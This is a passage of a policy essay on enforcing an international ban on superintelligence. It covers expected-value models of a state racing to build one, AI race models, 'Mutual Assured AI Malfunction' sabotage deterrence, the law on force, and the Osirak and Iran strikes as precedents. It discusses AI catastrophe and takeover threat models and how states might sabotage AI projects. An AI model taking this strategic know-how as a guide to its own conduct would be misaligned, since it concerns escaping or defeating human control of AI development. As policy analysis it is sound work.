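If V = 100, D = 1,000, q = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the left side is 0.1 × (95 − 50) = 4.5, so a penalty of 5 deters the government and a penalty of 4 doesn't. If the parties catch only half of all projects, the penalty has to exceed 9. They also have to impose the penalty before the project succeeds, since they may be unable to punish a government that controls a superintelligence.

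Making a racer less likely to succeed reduces the penalty needed to deter it. If a chip embargo cuts its chance of success, s, from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected gain falls to 2.25 and a penalty of 3 is enough. This is the main use of trade measures against a racer, and it works even if the racer doesn't care about lost trade. If the racer can make its own chips and s rises to 0.2, the expected gain is 9.

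Persuasion can work too. Each percentage point added to q lowers the expected gain by 1.1. A government that came to put the danger at 9% instead of 5% would lose almost its whole reason to race. With no penalty at all, racing stops paying once q exceeds

V / (V + D) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9%

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on persuasion. They think no state that understood the threat would reject a ban, because its leaders would not want to die either. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they allow that some state might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but the gamble is worthwhile in the example above, which uses the same odds.

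The calculation partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. They think catastrophe is close to certain, but with these values, a government would have reason to stay out of the race even if it thought the chance was only one in ten.

But their answer depends heavily on the word "understood". Experts disagree about the danger, and a government could study the evidence carefully and still put the risk at 3%. Its leaders may also value the outcomes differently. A ruler who expects to lose a war and be killed has less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a miracle weapon. If D is only 100, he will race at any risk below 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, since its leaders know a nuclear war would destroy them. That shows they avoid suicide when they can foresee it. It is weaker evidence that they wouldn't build a superintelligence, because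 they can own a bomb without setting it off, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence is itself fatal.

Another problem is that the racer counts only its own losses. If it has 1% of the world's people and everyone values survival equally, the world as a whole would lose 100,000. If the prize of 100 went to the racer alone, the gamble would be worth taking for the world only if q were below 0.1%. When q is between 0.1% and 9%, a government that fully understands the risk to itself can still impose an unacceptable risk on everyone else.

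If persuasion failed, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the major powers warn the unconvinced leader that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. The threatened response, which could include military action, is a large C in the calculation.

### What a working ban does to a lone racer

The formula so far assumes that nobody else will build superintelligence. That is roughly the situation a successful ban would create, and it is very different from an open race. Let w be the chance that somebody else builds it if the racer doesn't succeed, with the same danger q. For simplicity, suppose that losing the race costs nothing beyond the risk of catastrophe. The condition becomes

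s × [(1 − q)V − (1 − w)qD] > C

If somebody else is certain to build superintelligence (w = 1), the government faces the same danger of catastrophe whether it races or not, so it may as well try for the prize. As the ban gets more effective, w falls and the government's own project becomes the main source of danger to it. The table shows the danger at which racing stops being worthwhile, with V = 100, D = 1,000 and no penalty.

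| Chance that somebody else builds it | Racing stops paying when q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | never |
| 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 0% | 9% |

A working ban also makes the prize larger, because the only government with a superintelligence would have no rival to check its power. V might then rise well above 100. Cutting w from 90% to zero makes the danger count for ten times as much, so the prize would have to grow tenfold to offset this. If w starts at 50%, the prize only has to double. A ban imposed when the race already looks slow could therefore make racing more attractive to a government that expects complete domination.

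A racer might also misjudge how long it would be alone. MIRI warns that if other countries discovered the project and doubted that they could stop it, they might abandon the ban and race too. The racer would then face competition again and might not get the larger prize. Supporters of racing between great powers often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they overestimate the winner's reward and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

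A joint laboratory inside the treaty zone also changes an outsider's incentive to race. Suppose the outsider thinks the laboratory has an even chance of building a safe superintelligence. If it expects a share of the benefits worth 20, its gain from racing falls from 4.5 to 3.5, because it would give up that share by winning. If it instead expects to be dominated, with a loss of 50, its gain rises to 7, and a penalty of 5 no longer deters it. The laboratory's promises to non-members could therefore matter as much as the penalties.

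If the outsider thinks the laboratory's superintelligence would be as dangerous as its own, the earlier table applies. With an even chance that the laboratory succeeds, the outsider keeps racing unless it puts the danger at 17% or higher, compared with 9% under a complete halt. Governments running a joint project would have to convince outsiders as well as themselves that the project was safe.

### What race models add

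The calculation treats the danger as fixed, but a developer can usually reduce it by working more slowly. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) repeats their set-up. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing.

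Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety σ, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to σ − Δ, and victory would then be worth σ − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)σ. The runner-up holds back as long as

σ ≤ Δ / e

so the leader can afford more caution when it is further ahead or less hated. If capabilities are spread evenly, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). With μ = e = 1, the winner's average safety is 33% with two teams and 17% with five. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, it comes to μ/(en), or 50% with two teams and 20% with five.

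More competitors therefore make the race more dangerous, and so does better information about them. A ban that removed all but one team would remove the pressure from rivals, and the last team could choose full safety. But Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone now knows how to use extra time to make superintelligence safe. A lone team would also have to finish before the parties to the ban discovered and stopped it, so it might neglect safety as much as if it had a rival. Inspectors make cheating harder while the ban holds by revealing how far each country has got, but that information could make the race more reckless if the ban collapsed.

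Later models broadly support the idea that competition reduces caution. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that share the risk of a disaster race forever if the risk is low and don't race at all if it is high, which resembles the 9% threshold in the calculation above. Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result because the two models concern different situations. Secrecy can make teams more careful once they are racing and still make it harder for them to agree to slow down.

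In other models, a careless developer harms only itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer who ignores safety moves faster and spends less, but may suffer a setback. Suppose it moves 1.5 times as fast, the final prize is large and a setback wipes out its gains. Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones if the chance of a setback exceeds 33%. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, so it does better by ignoring safety until that chance reaches 67%. Between 33% and 67%, both developers would gain from an enforced safety rule. With superintelligence, a rival's mistake could also kill the careful developer, so being careful protects it less.

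*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that customers find out about unsafe work and refuse to buy the product. An import ban would have a similar effect on a company in a host country. It would hardly affect a government that wanted superintelligence for its own use and had no customers to lose.

All these models assume that developers make calculated decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) observed people playing a simple race game. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Volunteers in a game are very different from governments, but an outsider to an AI ban would probably start behind. If the treaty parties stopped development completely, the outsider could catch up without taking such risks.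 If they kept advancing in a joint laboratory, the outsider would stay behind and might become more reckless, although it would also have less chance of winning.

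## Stopping outsiders by sabotage or force

If trade measures and persuasion fail to stop a state outside the agreement from pursuing superintelligence, the parties must either accept its project or disable it. They would have little legal basis for disabling it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. A state that never joined the ban therefore wouldn't violate it by training a forbidden model, just as Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, didn't violate that treaty by testing a nuclear bomb.

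### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force. Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. But training a model in a data centre isn't an armed attack, and the data centre's owner may not intend one.

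Scher and colleagues nevertheless justify the use of force in MIRI's draft under Article 51, arguing that the scale and speed of the danger may require countries to act first. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its people would find this convincing. The holdout's lawyers would reply that the same argument would allow any country to bomb a rival whose inventions it fears. The parties can't settle this in their own treaty, because it doesn't bind the holdout and the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

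All UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions, authorise force or require every state to pass certain laws. It did the last of these with Resolution 1540, after the Khan network was exposed. A similar resolution could legally oblige every government to ban large training runs, including governments that had refused to sign the treaty.

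Such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Even if the United States and China wanted it, Russia, France or Britain could block it to protect its own programme or a friendly state's. France, the home of Mistral, is one of the likelier holdouts. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously, but it targeted terrorists and smugglers and did not require any permanent member to give up a weapon.

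### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think the great powers would stop each other from building superintelligence anyway. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former Google CEO, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that a country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would expect the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the machine, so it would damage the project before it was finished, first covertly and then by open attack if that failed. Since every government would expect this, none would make a serious attempt to build superintelligence.

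The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat to answer a nuclear attack with another, but under MAIM the damage comes first rather than in retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it doesn't matter whether the victim knows who did it, as long as the project fails. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to do so.

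MAIM works only if rivals can see each other's projects, can damage them badly enough to matter, and are willing to risk a war by doing so. Critics have questioned each of these assumptions.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that foreign intelligence services can count chips and data centres but may miss a better method of building AI. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they had strong reasons to be watching. American spies might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. The United States made a similar mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

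Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the activity most worth stopping, thousands of AIs doing AI research without people, would probably run for months or years before it produced superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Developers also approach full automation gradually, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that vague limits can deter too, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But the public may never notice when AIs take over most of the research, while a grid failure would be obvious to everyone.

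Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. A ban makes this possible because any large unmonitored cluster would be suspect, whatever it was running. Under MAIM, both sides keep developing AI, so each has to judge how far the other has got.

The second assumption looks stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are enormous, give off a lot of heat and can't easily go underground, while security at most AI companies is lax. Protecting everything would take years and slow the work. Abecassis accepts that sabotage would do damage but doubts that it would stop a project, because developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier copy. He notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11%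 of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, and both projects slowed but continued.

Projects may not stay vulnerable to sabotage, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, observes that projects would need security good enough to keep criminals from stealing the models but poor enough for rival governments to watch and damage the work. A country that expects sabotage has good reason to improve its security past that point.

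The third assumption, that sabotage is worth the risk of war, is the most doubtful between great powers. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would persuade anyone to stop, because a country that gives up its project loses as much as one whose rivals wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. A ban doesn't depend on deterring the holdout's government, because the parties only need its project to fail.

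Others doubt that governments would be frightened enough to act. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, so neither is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn those few months into an overwhelming lead.

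Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all power. If so, he gives 60% that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and then 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together,

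0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

A one-in-four chance of slowing AI by six months or more is worth having, but nobody who wanted twenty years for safe work could rely on it.

Mazarr would have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, prepare their societies to withstand accidents and misuse, and hide, disperse and protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to limits on AI progress. Resilience makes sense if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives slowly and at different times in different fields. But if a single successful project could kill everyone, the defences around data centres would also protect the project that had to be stopped.

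### Force under the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft sets rules for protective actions such as sabotage and air strikes. Before acting against a suspected project, a government would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, though it could skip these steps in an emergency. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate. These rules apply whether or not the country hosting the project has joined the treaty.

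The attacking government would have to publish a statement naming what it had targeted and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change the regime, and it would have to stop once the coalition confirmed that the threat was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. Most treaties leave such terms implicit, but Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think a clear warning deters better and makes abuse harder.

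The rules restrain a careful government better than a reckless one. Any party may act on evidence it considers credible, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The holdout has not promised to refrain from retaliating.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept force for the same purpose. In a 2023 article in *Time*, quoted in MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts even a war to save humanity, if the holdout chooses to escalate. Yudkowsky and Soares hope a clear warning from the major powers would make force unnecessary.

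### A holdout with nuclear weapons

This plan is much harder to apply to a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Seven countries besides the United States and China have them. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. They have still fought smaller conflicts, as when India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other for four days in May 2025. A strike on one remote data centre might stay limited in the same way, because no sane government would start a nuclear war over a building. But the holdout might see it as the start of a larger attack, especially if the building also served its armed forces.

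Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the project is. Suppose a strike would halve the chance that the project kills everyone, but has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a third of humanity. If q is the chance of extinction without the strike, and only people alive today count, the strike saves lives on average when

0.5 × q > 0.05 × ⅓

or when q is above about 3%. If halving the danger takes five strikes, each with the same 5% risk, the chance of war rises to 23% and q has to be above 15%. These numbers are invented, but they show that attacking even a nuclear power could be reasonable for someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view that catastrophe is close to certain. Someone who puts the danger at 2% should not do it even once.

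A holdout would find the threat of force hard to believe. It is building superintelligence because it thinks the danger is small, and it may suspect that the governments threatening it privately agree. A coalition could make its threat more credible through visible sacrifices, such as shutting down its own most profitable AI projects. This would be harder for a coalition that ran a joint laboratory, because it would be threatening war over work it was doing itself, and the holdout could reasonably conclude that it wanted a monopoly.

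A coalition could also attack because of a false alarm. If it waits until it is sure, it may be too late, but if it attacks on suspicion, it will eventually bomb something harmless. That would be a crime and an embarrassment if the target were in a small country, and it could lead to millions of deaths if the target were in a nuclear power.

### Osirak, 1981

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and these attacks are the best available evidence of what force can do. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq meant to use it to make bombs. Unlike Israel, Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and under inspection.

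Twelve days later the Security Council, with the United States voting in favour, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. It also said that Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. Israel neither paid compensation nor opened the sites, and the Council imposed no sanctions. A coalition that bombed a data centre could expect a similar condemnation, or in practice might face an even weaker response if its members held vetoes.

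Historians still dispute whether the raid helped. Its defenders say that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have had a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no fully developed weapons programme before the attack and that the attack prompted it to start one in secret. She also found that losing the reactor forced Iraq to pursue a bomb by enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult.

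Both effects can be real. The raid destroyed Iraq's visible reactor, which it never managed to replace, and ten years later Iraq still had no bomb. But by then it had built a programme in secret that came close to producing one. That programme ended only after Iraq was defeated in the 1991 war and inspectors gained the right to search almost anywhere. An AI project could go into hiding more quickly, since its researchers could carry their work out of the country on a disk.

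### Iran, 2025

On June 22, 2025, nine days after Israel began an air campaign against Iran, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. The circumstances were unusually favourable for an attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons, Israel had already weakened Iran's air defences, and inspectors had been describing the plants for years. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar in response, and a ceasefire followed within two days.

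President Trump said Iran's nuclear sites had been "obliterated". An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. The estimates differ partly because a weapons programme depends on more than the machines that were destroyed. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to the level a bomb needs, and afterwards nobody outside Iran could be sure where it was.

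In July Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in September the UN's earlier sanctions came back into force. At the end of 2025 inspectors still hadn't been able to check the stock of uranium. The United States had damaged the plants but could no longer see much of what remained. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban. It shows that a great power will attack a weaker country's programme and that this needn't start a long war at once, but it is much weaker evidence that such an attack ends the danger.

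### What a delay is worth

A holdout that loses its data centre still has its researchers, and a sensible one keeps copies of its code and latest model elsewhere. These copies are like Iran's missing uranium, but small enough to carry in a pocket. The attack destroys chips and buildings, so the delay depends mostly on how soon the holdout can replace them.

Suppose it can do so in a year. If its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and methods account for half of its progress, the attack delays it by only six months. Even if the delay is a full year, the parties will have to attack again. The table shows how many attacks, each gaining a year, would hold back the outsider from the earlier example for 20 years. That outsider is half a year behind and needs a further year of work at the frontier's pace to reach the dangerous level. The last column assumes that each attack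 has a 90% chance of success and that a single failure lets the project finish.

| Outsider's pace | Years to the dangerous level if left alone | Successful attacks needed | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frontier pace | 1.5 | 19 | 14% |
| Half | 3 | 17 | 17% |
| A tenth | 15 | 5 | 59% |

No government would plan to bomb the same country nineteen times. Even five attacks would be closer to a permanent war than a last resort, and the targets would get harder to find after each one.

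An attack causes a much longer delay if the holdout can't replace its chips. Suppose an embargo is in force and an early attack destroys 90% of them. By AI 2040's rule of thumb, a tenth of the chips supports about a fifth of the research speed, so the outsider that would have needed 15 years now needs 75. The surviving chips would also wear out. The attack could therefore delay the target by decades, compared with months if it could buy replacements. This fits the raid on Iraq, which helped mainly by destroying something that Iraq could neither build nor buy again.

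### Where force can replace consent

The treaty parties' ability to stop projects can replace enforcement by the local government only in some countries. It is most likely to work in a country that imports all its chips, has no nuclear weapons and has no great power protecting it. The parties could watch for large data centres and refuse to sell the country chips. If it built a large data centre anyway, they could disable the site with a reasonable chance that the damage would last. They wouldn't need the country to sign the treaty, and in most cases the embargo would make an attack unnecessary.

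A country without nuclear weapons can still deter an attack. In 1994, years before North Korea tested a bomb, the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor but negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. A holdout that could threaten a vulnerable neighbour, or that controls a vital shipping route, might be almost as safe from attack as a nuclear power.

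Against the seven other nuclear-armed states, the parties would have to rely mainly on denying them chips. That might be enough for North Korea or Pakistan, which have few chips and no way to make advanced ones. Relying on it would be risky with France, Britain or India, where companies already run large data centres, so the ban would need those governments' agreement. It could not work against the United States or China. If either refused the ban, the other would again have to threaten sabotage, under something like MAIM, and it might not dare to carry out the threat.

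Force also stops being useful once a dangerous project fits into a site with about 1,000 chips, which foreign intelligence agencies might miss. Suppose again that training to the dangerous level takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and that the requirement falls threefold a year. In a little over three years, 1,000 chips could complete the training within a year. An attacker would have to find the site first, which would take searches on the ground. Only the local government can carry those out unless the country is occupied.
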